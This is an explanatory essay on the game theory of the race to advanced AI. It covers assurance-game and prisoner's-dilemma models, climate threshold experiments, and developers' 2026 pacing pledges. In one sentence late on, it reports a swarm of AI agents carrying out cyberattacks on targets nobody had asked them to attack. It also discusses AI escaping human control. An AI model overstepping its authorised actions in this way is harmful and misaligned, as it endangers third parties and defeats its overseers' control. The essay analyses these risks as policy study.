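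In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can keep players cooperating. According to Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, this threat is weaker in a race to AGI because AGI arrives once and whoever gets there first may not have to play again. They found that cooperation was easier to sustain when AGI was unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brought large benefits in the meantime.

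### The case for an assurance game

Abraham and colleagues also showed that the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, despite their title. In their basic model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. With equal effort each has a 50% chance of coming first, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

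(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game when c is larger. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Accelerating is then worth 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the countries can trust each other to hold back if the shared cost is above 12. If it is below 12, each will accelerate whatever the other does, even though the danger is the same whether one accelerates or both do. Thin ice alone does not guarantee an assurance game. The prize also has to be small enough.

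*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives an even simpler version. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it alone, that side gains W if it keeps control of the system, but everyone loses D if it doesn't. If q is the chance of losing control, building alone beats mutual restraint only when (1 − q)W > qD, so q must be below W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post was responding to a writer who had claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", which would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

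The LessWrong post points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. At 10%, the post's argument holds if they regard doom as more than nine times as bad as victory is good, which seems easy to accept. One reader was less sure, replying that superintelligence might let its builders live more or less for ever. To someone who otherwise expects to die of old age, winning could be nearly as good as doom is bad.

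*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race, where a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control. In one case, the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By the paper's formulas, racing is then the only stable outcome if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 9 times, the states are in an assurance game, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above that, each state does best to pause even if the other races. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the one behind races to catch up, which a game between identical players cannot show.

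Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same three possibilities in a model of two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Of the two strategies, racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the danger is low. Either can be stable at intermediate levels, and only pacing is stable at high levels. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their newest systems can do, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The same firms could therefore move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game as their systems became more dangerous, even if they remained just as selfish.

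### Disagreement about the danger

All these models assume that the players agree about the odds, but real developers disagree, and in the example where risks add up this can put them in different games. A developer that thinks each racer adds 1 percentage point of risk expects to be 3 points ahead if all five race, so it would reject an agreement to stop even if enforcement were perfect. One that thinks each adds 5 points is in the prisoner's dilemma and should want an agreement. One that thinks each adds 10 points should stop at once, whatever the others do. The thresholds between these games, 1.6 and 8 points, are well within the range of disagreement among experts.

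Disagreement about the risk can do even more harm in an assurance game. A developer that puts the total risk below 8% will race even if the other four hold back. Once the others know that one developer is racing, they do better to race too. The most optimistic of the five therefore decides for all of them, and that developer is quite likely to be wrong about the risk.

Grace's sprinter makes a different mistake by thinking only that Bob would be more dangerous. This is a serious argument if the danger depends on who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a well-known model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which teams trade safety for speed, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. A team's care reduces the risk only if that team wins, so a team that trusts itself has a reason to try to win. But every team can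 believe it is the most careful, and at most one can be right. A developer that believes this, and also believes that others will build the technology anyway, can regard its own racing as a safety measure.

### Who would control the result

Governments may also fear a rival's success more than an accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, because any system powerful enough to defeat a great power would also threaten the state that built it. But they also give an example in which a state builds one anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance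 that China will build one if America does not. It considers Chinese dominance no better than losing control, so it builds the system despite the risk of human extinction.

Katzke and Futerman's example depends on the 20% chance of a secret Chinese project. If inspections could cut that to 5%, the same government with the same fears would do better to wait. The fear of losing to a rival raises the amount of trust a developer needs before holding back, but it does not turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody loses to a rival that has also stopped. In the fixed-risk version of the example, suppose that a developer that holds back while others race loses a further 10 because someone it distrusts ends up in charge, and that it could avoid this loss by racing. To hold back, it then needs to be 51% confident that all four rivals will too, up from 32%.

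### Which version fits AI?

It is hard to tell from developers' public statements whether they are in an assurance game, where each would stop if it knew the others had, or a prisoner's dilemma, where each would carry on even then. Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Musk, Altman and Hassabis soon backed the idea. Developers would be expected to support a rule that bound everybody in either game. Their behavior would differ only if they knew that all their rivals had stopped. No frontier developer has been in that position, though experimenters have put volunteers in rather similar ones.

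How incentives change probably depends on the decision. Releasing a new model a month early, with one fewer round of testing, adds a little risk and may win a lot of customers. The risks add up when several companies do this, so the situation looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Building the first system that could escape everyone's control is more like stepping onto thin ice, at least for a developer that puts the danger at 10% or more and thinks extinction would be far worse than victory would be good. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in such games, makes a similar distinction, treating capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But a company may reach the point of building such a system through a series of ordinary product decisions, each of which benefited it at the time.

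The two games also call for different remedies. In an assurance game, it may be enough for inspectors to show each developer that the others have stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer shown the same evidence would still gain 3 by racing, so the inspectors would also need the power to fine it.

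## Does fear of a shared catastrophe make rivals hold back?

People who compare AI to an asteroid usually assume that everyone would cooperate once they understood the danger. Economists can test this assumption with a game whose rules include a shared danger, so that no player can doubt it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports such a test with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. The researchers wanted to learn about climate change but did not tell the students.

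The students played once, in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten poker chips to the group at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, for a maximum of €11. Every chip contributed earned each player in the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody could finish in debt.

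The group had only 100 cheap chips, so it had to buy 50 expensive ones to avoid the loss. Players each spent €6 and went home with €32.50 if everyone contributed 15 chips, compared with €16 if nobody contributed. Before buying anything, every player proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution. The whole group saw these figures, but they were not binding.

Ten groups played this version. Another ten knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, ten knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and ten faced both uncertainties. After everyone had contributed, a volunteer spun a wheel to set the unknown figures.

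| What players did not know | Average group target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Catastrophe in ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | Avoided in 8 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | Avoided in 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | Certain in 9, 93% likely in 1 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | Certain in 7, 80% to 91% likely in 3 |

Groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe in 18 of 20 games. When groups did not know it, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 games and at least 80% likely in the other four, and a spin of a wheel then triggered it in all four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

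With a known threshold, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Two of the 200 contributed far less and caused both failures, which made up a tenth of the games. With an unknown threshold, groups set higher targets and pledged slightly more, but most players broke their pledges, and groups contributed about half of what they had promised. The theory predicted that players would contribute nothing, but only about 30% did so. A slightly larger share contributed exactly ten chips, which cost one euro in total.

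### Why the threshold matters so much

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and nine of the ten players contribute 15 each. The tenth player saves €6 by contributing nothing but triggers the €15 loss, so even a selfish player should contribute. This is an assurance game, and the pledges help because they show each player what the others intend.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. With the usual 5 cents, each player gains 20 cents from the chip, and the group gains €2. But an expensive chip costs its buyer €1, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The players understand the danger just as well as before, and on average it is just as large.

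Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, set out the theory behind this result. When countries know the threshold, and the damage from crossing it would far exceed the expense of avoiding it, the threat of catastrophe can deter them from contributing too little, as a fine would. When the threshold is uncertain, the risk rises gradually, and each country's own contribution changes it only a little. Barrett concluded that fear of an uncertain threshold makes cooperation more important but not more likely. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), reviewing earlier experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reported that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold at all.

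People who know the threshold may still fail to cooperate if they cannot talk to each other. Barrett described an earlier game by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which six players had €40 each and needed to contribute a total of €120 over ten rounds. If they fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing everything they had left. Half of the ten groups failed, and Barrett thought this was almost certainly because the rules barred players from communicating.

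### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

In 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They kept the game the same but narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Hurlstone and colleagues report that no group avoided catastrophe when the range was 100 to 200, 135 to 165 or 140 to 160, but four in ten did when it was 145 to 155.

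The payoffs explain why the change came where it did. If the range is w chips wide, an expensive chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/w, so buying it is in a player's own interest only when

0.05 + 15/w > 1

This requires a range of less than about 16 chips, so 145 to 155 is narrow enough but 140 to 160 is too wide.

Countries might start to cooperate once warning signs showed them roughly where the threshold was. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in groups of six. Each player began with $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, its players lost 90% of their remaining money. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance.

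Some groups received an unexpected warning halfway through. Learning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 did not help, and these groups had a 38% chance of success. Learning that it was between $108 and $132 raised contributions significantly, and these groups had a 61% chance of success. But with only ten groups in each version, the difference between 61% and 42% was not statistically significant. Hurlstone and colleagues were also worried that the better-informed groups were so willing to risk missing the threshold. They contributed $124 on average, though another $8 between six people would have made them completely safe. Only two of the ten groups reached $132.

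Publicity seems to be a weak substitute for knowing the threshold. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a later game with a "name-and-shame" design. Players pledged more under this design, but they contributed barely more than they would have without it, and usually less than they had promised.

Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, used simple game theory to explain when countries avert a catastrophe. He argued that rational players will sometimes make a catastrophe certain even though they could avoid it and would all be better off if they did. In other circumstances they will act together to prevent it, and some factors that seem important may make no difference. He applied this to climate change, the millennium bug, drug resistance and nuclear arms control. The millennium bug was an easy case because everyone knew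 the date on which old software might fail, and an organisation that repaired its computers protected itself. Drug resistance is harder because nobody knows exactly how much antibiotic use is too much, and each unnecessary prescription adds only a little to the danger.

### Where is the threshold for AI?

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control, or whether there is a single level at which this becomes likely. The students with an uncertain threshold knew that every number between 100 and 200 was equally likely, but AI developers have no such range. It is unclear how much worse that makes things. A short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments found that groups do better when they know the odds of each possible threshold, while others found no significant effect.

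In the 2012 experiment, the smallest possible loss was €10, more than the €6 a player could save by contributing nothing. No player had reason to think the loss might be zero, but some people think that about AI. The experiment therefore does not show that disagreement about how bad an AI catastrophe would be does not matter.

Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon, is the closest thing AI has to an early warning signal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains the purpose of such tests with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, safety research widens the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely, while other research increases the capabilities that AI systems have. Tests track both, so that developers can stop before their systems leave the safe range. If a developer will not stop, the tests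 lose much of their value. Racing makes the warnings easier to ignore, and it also makes them worse because researchers have less time to study systems at each level of capability.

A warning would also have to convince every rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. In Perth, everyone in a group saw the same new range on screen at the same time and had no reason to doubt it. But a developer told by a competitor's safety team that the next model will be too dangerous may reasonably wonder whether the competitor just wants it to slow down.

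### What a game for €15 can show

Technology companies differ from the Magdeburg students in the experiments, and some of the differences make cooperation on AI look easier than the experiments imply. Developers deal with one another repeatedly, as players did in the ten-round games. An unknown threshold did less harm in those games, where the chance of success was 42%, compared with almost zero in the one-off game. Unequal players can cooperate too. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues with three rich players and three poor ones. Groups succeeded far more often when players could make pledges, because the rich could signal that they would make up for what the poor could not afford.

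If the loss in the 2012 game had been €150 instead of €15, each expensive chip between 100 and 200 would have been worth €1.55 to the player who bought it, more than its €1 price. Selfish players could then have cooperated despite the uncertainty. Barrett similarly argued that if the possible loss from a climate catastrophe were unlimited, as in the economist Martin Weitzman's theory, every country should want to do all it could, whether or not others joined in. So the experiments show only that people failed to cooperate when the threshold was unknown and the loss was 15 times the price of an expensive chip. Extinction is a far larger loss, but a company deciding whether to delay one model may think the delay would reduce that risk by only a tiny amount.

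Cooperation on AI looks harder than cooperation in these games. The most important difference is that AI developers create the danger themselves, and the one that builds the most capable system can win the others' customers. In the games, the experimenters created the danger, and a player who contributed nothing kept some money but took none from the other players.

### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a contest of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

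Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

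s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike one another more, or when cutting corners does more to help them win.

More surprisingly, teams also tend to take fewer precautions when they know more. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where μ is 2, meaning that the highest possible capability gives a team twice the advantage of dropping all its precautions.

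| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the danger depends on how close the race is. A leader far ahead can be careful and still win. But if enmity is 1 and the runner-up is only 0.1 behind, the leader sets its safety at 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

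In this model, ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two teams, μ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now release and test models every few months, so they know much more about how their capabilities compare.

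Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy, because the firms in their model can respond to what they learn. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, so information about a rival can only affect how hard the team races. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down together and speed up again if one of them cheats. Secrecy makes this harder, unless the danger is so high that they can keep to a slower pace no matter how late they would discover cheating. Information about a rival can therefore be harmful in a race but still help firms keep an agreement. However, both firms in this model always know where the safe limit is, so the model leaves out the uncertainty that made most of the students fail.

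Sharing technology might help more than knowing how advanced a rival is. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace that best served their joint interests. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing would also help foreign rivals. A company that slows down on its own achieves much less, because its rivals slow down by a smaller amount.

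### Racing with eyes open

Researchers have recently modeled whether a large enough danger would stop a race by itself. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they judge the danger correctly and would expect to be better off if AGI were never achieved. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions the common belief that a sufficiently terrible outcome must restrain competitors. It argues that if states see coming second as infinitely bad, they will rationally remove safeguards to go faster. That conclusion depends heavily on states seeing the loss as infinite, because a government that thinks defeat would be very bad, but not as bad as extinction, still has something to lose by racing.

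The experiment closest to an AI race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people recruited online played in pairs as competing companies for at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices might lose everything. For a player who chose unsafe development every round, the chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment.

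Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on how often people chose unsafe development. It should have made them more careful, because at 90% the only stable strategy of the four simple ones the researchers compared was to start safely and then copy the other player. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices, and it had not predicted the Magdeburg students' choices either. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

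These patterns are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because the researchers found them only after the effects they had planned to test for failed to appear. The players also risked only their own winnings. A company in a real race would be risking other people's lives as well, which might make its managers more careful. But if people take the same risks whether their own chance of losing everything is 60% or 90%, telling AI developers that the danger is greater than they thought may not slow them down much while a rival is ahead.

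## Why do AI developers treat the danger as coming anyway?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They saw a real risk that AI capabilities would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories help create the danger, but each can see it as the product of a race that would continue without them.

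Developers can come to see a risk they create themselves as an external one. In the five-developer example with a fixed risk, a developer that expects at least one of the other four to race faces a 25% chance of catastrophe whether or not it races too. It can no more control its rivals' choices than an asteroid's orbit. But all five developers can reason this way at once, and the danger comes entirely from their combined choices.

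### The argument for building it anyway

Amodei has explained at length why someone who fears AI might build it. Not building it, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), gives the reasoning behind Anthropic's founding. Put as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

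1. Several companies and states can build very powerful AI, and at least one will do so even if a particular developer stops.
2. That developer's stopping would therefore delay the danger very little.
3. A careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome safer, through its own systems and through its influence on rivals.
4. Its presence does not speed up the race by enough to cancel this benefit.

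Amodei thinks somebody will inevitably build AI, but he would object to the suggestion that he treats the danger as inevitable too. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, and thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. A company that thought the odds were fixed would have no reason to do safety research.

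Governments can make the same argument with China in place of a rival company. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Anthropic also argues, in a paper on how the United States and China might stand in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated the company's argument with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds the system, but only 60% if someone else does. By that estimate, stopping alone raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, so it is a bad bet.

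This calculation assumes that someone else is certain to build the system if the developer stops. If the chance of that is r, stopping leaves a risk of r × 40%, which is lower than the 20% risk from building it whenever r is below 50%. If the developer is only slightly more careful than its rivals, so that the risks are 20% and 25%, stopping is safer whenever r is below 80%. A developer that relies on this argument therefore needs to be fairly sure that someone else would build the system, and even more sure if its rivals are nearly as careful as it is.

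### How replaceable is one developer?

A single American company is quite replaceable. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company with a three-month lead shut down, a rival might reach the same point about three months later. That delay would be much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

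All the American companies together are harder to replace. If they stopped, Chinese developers might need 6 to 12 months to catch up, perhaps longer. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) points out that Chinese companies learn from American ones. They can distil American models, which means training their own systems on the outputs of better ones, and they can steal models and algorithms. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. China's progress therefore depends partly on America's, and a government that treats it as fixed will underestimate what slowing down could achieve.

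The China argument also gets weaker as the American lead grows. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial, and a country that far ahead can give up some of its lead for safety. Amodei seems to agree. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers the China objection by noting that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

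In 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence warning about extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan asked whether the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they wrote, the industry leaders among the signatories should "immediately shut down their data centres" and hand everything over to national governments. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed, so a company worried that its rivals would carry on could have sought a joint halt with the most important of them. Together, the three companies could have stopped most of the frontier work of the time, though Meta and the Chinese companies would have remained.

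Lazar and colleagues did not think extinction was so close, and suspected that most signatories didn't either. They argued that the future of AI is "fundamentally within our collective control", perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. This is compatible with the first premise of the developers' argument, because developers can collectively control a danger that none of them can control alone.

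### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

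The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, only about 6% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the true figure was slightly higher.

The figure comes from the project's computer model of AI progress, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The model tracks effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and estimates how much of it a developer needs before AI can take over coding. One way to estimate that amount is to measure how much AI already speeds up software engineers and extrapolate the trend. As AI improves, it also speeds up the research that produces the next system. The forecasters can add a restriction to the model and see how much later each milestone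 arrives.

Delaying a training run makes little difference in this model because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods with help from their existing models, so the January run should produce a better system than a November run would have.

Amodei committed Anthropic to a second restriction as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. He proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of both waiting periods, assuming that developers kept to them as AI took over more of the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

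| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies again to each new model. But Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited, because researchers continue working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

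The estimated delay is only two or three days because Anthropic's own research continues, so the estimate does not show that acting alone is useless. A company that also stopped its research might delay the frontier by as much as its lead over the next company, which is probably weeks or months. For a longer delay, it would need its rivals to stop too. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement.

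It is also unclear whether the delay was a sacrifice. Another commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that faking a pause so publicly would risk someone inside the company exposing it. Rivals deciding whether to slow down in response would want better evidence of a real pause than the risk of a leak.

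### Does joining the race speed it up?

Amodei admits "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. He thinks a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues more bluntly that Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages others to do the same.

The effect on the commenter's numbers can be large. They assume that a developer that keeps building will finish first. Suppose instead that it has a one-in-three chance of doing so, with the same 20% risk from its own system and 40% from a rival's. If it stays in the race, the overall chance of disaster is about 33%, compared with 40% if it leaves. Staying helps, but by 7 percentage points instead of 20. Now suppose that its presence makes the rivals hurry, and that the risk from their systems rises from 40% to 50%. The overall chance of disaster is then

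(1/3 × 20%) + (2/3 × 50%) = 40%

and the benefit has gone. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, gives some reason to expect an effect in this direction. Nobody has measured its size for Anthropic or any other company. Doing so would require knowing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without the competition, and Anthropic's effect on their safety practices is just as hard to measure.

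Amodei's claim that his company's record "validates the overall strategy" is therefore too strong. The record can show that Anthropic sometimes gave up revenue for safety, as he says it did, but not what its rivals would have done if it had never existed.

### When everyone believes it

A developer that expects its rivals to race makes a race more likely, whereas astronomers who expect an asteroid to hit Earth do not make an impact more likely. The developer starts racing, and its rivals see this and conclude that they were right to expect a race too. After a few years, they all have plenty of evidence that nobody will stop, but all of that evidence comes from their own behavior.

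The belief that the danger is coming anyway is self-fulfilling only if the developers are in something like an assurance game, where each would hold back if it expected the others to. A company that would race regardless, because it thinks the danger is tiny or the prize enormous, is a real obstacle, and its rivals are right to expect it to carry on. The developers' argument is most doubtful when they assume, without checking, that their rivals would race regardless.

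On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X. He had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He asked other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). The excuse that it's happening anyway is even more tempting for an employee than for a company, since a company that loses one researcher can usually hire another.

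Four days later, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, citing two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), Reuters described the leaders as calling for a "pause", but Amodei had asked for less. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it.

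His plan had three steps. The first, and the only one Anthropic committed to, was to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The second was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and some of that coordination might need government help to be lawful. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

By mid-September each leading developer knew that the others said they wanted to slow down. If each had been racing only because it believed the others wouldn't slow down, this should have weakened its reason to continue. Some restraint did follow, including Anthropic's delay. But the employees had already pointed out in their statement that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and a public endorsement does not supply them. The Magdeburg students who did not know the threshold also made generous pledges, then contributed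 about half of what they had promised. A company can rationally doubt its rivals' promises, even if its doubts help keep the race going.

Lifland suggests a way for a country to test the belief that a rival would build superintelligence anyway. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would give up some of its lead if the talks failed, but the attempt would produce evidence that racing cannot produce about what China would do.

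### What a developer would lose by leaving

The best reply is that a developer that leaves the frontier loses its influence over those that stay. Amodei calls his alternative a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A company without a competitive product would find it harder to attract those candidates. Anthropic can also publish safety methods for others to adopt.

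Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. If he is right, pausing too early uses up time that would be more useful later.

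Anthropic's influence may extend to governments. According to Amodei, after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. It is uncertain whether Anthropic's example caused this, but Anthropic could not have set that example if it had closed in 2023.

These are good reasons for a developer to stay near the frontier, but weaker reasons to lead. Mowshowitz points out that a company can race to the top on safety from second place, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. A developer a few months back could study nearly the same models and hire many of the same people, and would do less to set the pace of development. It would probably also earn less, so it is hard to tell whether a company wants to be first for influence or for revenue.

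### Should anyone trust the companies' warnings?

Lazar and colleagues were suspicious of the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement. They warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire to humanity and also "be trusted as the firefighters". In their view, the greatest risks from technology have come from people using it to gain wealth and power, and the leaders who signed were in the best position to do that. The regulation those leaders proposed would strengthen that position.

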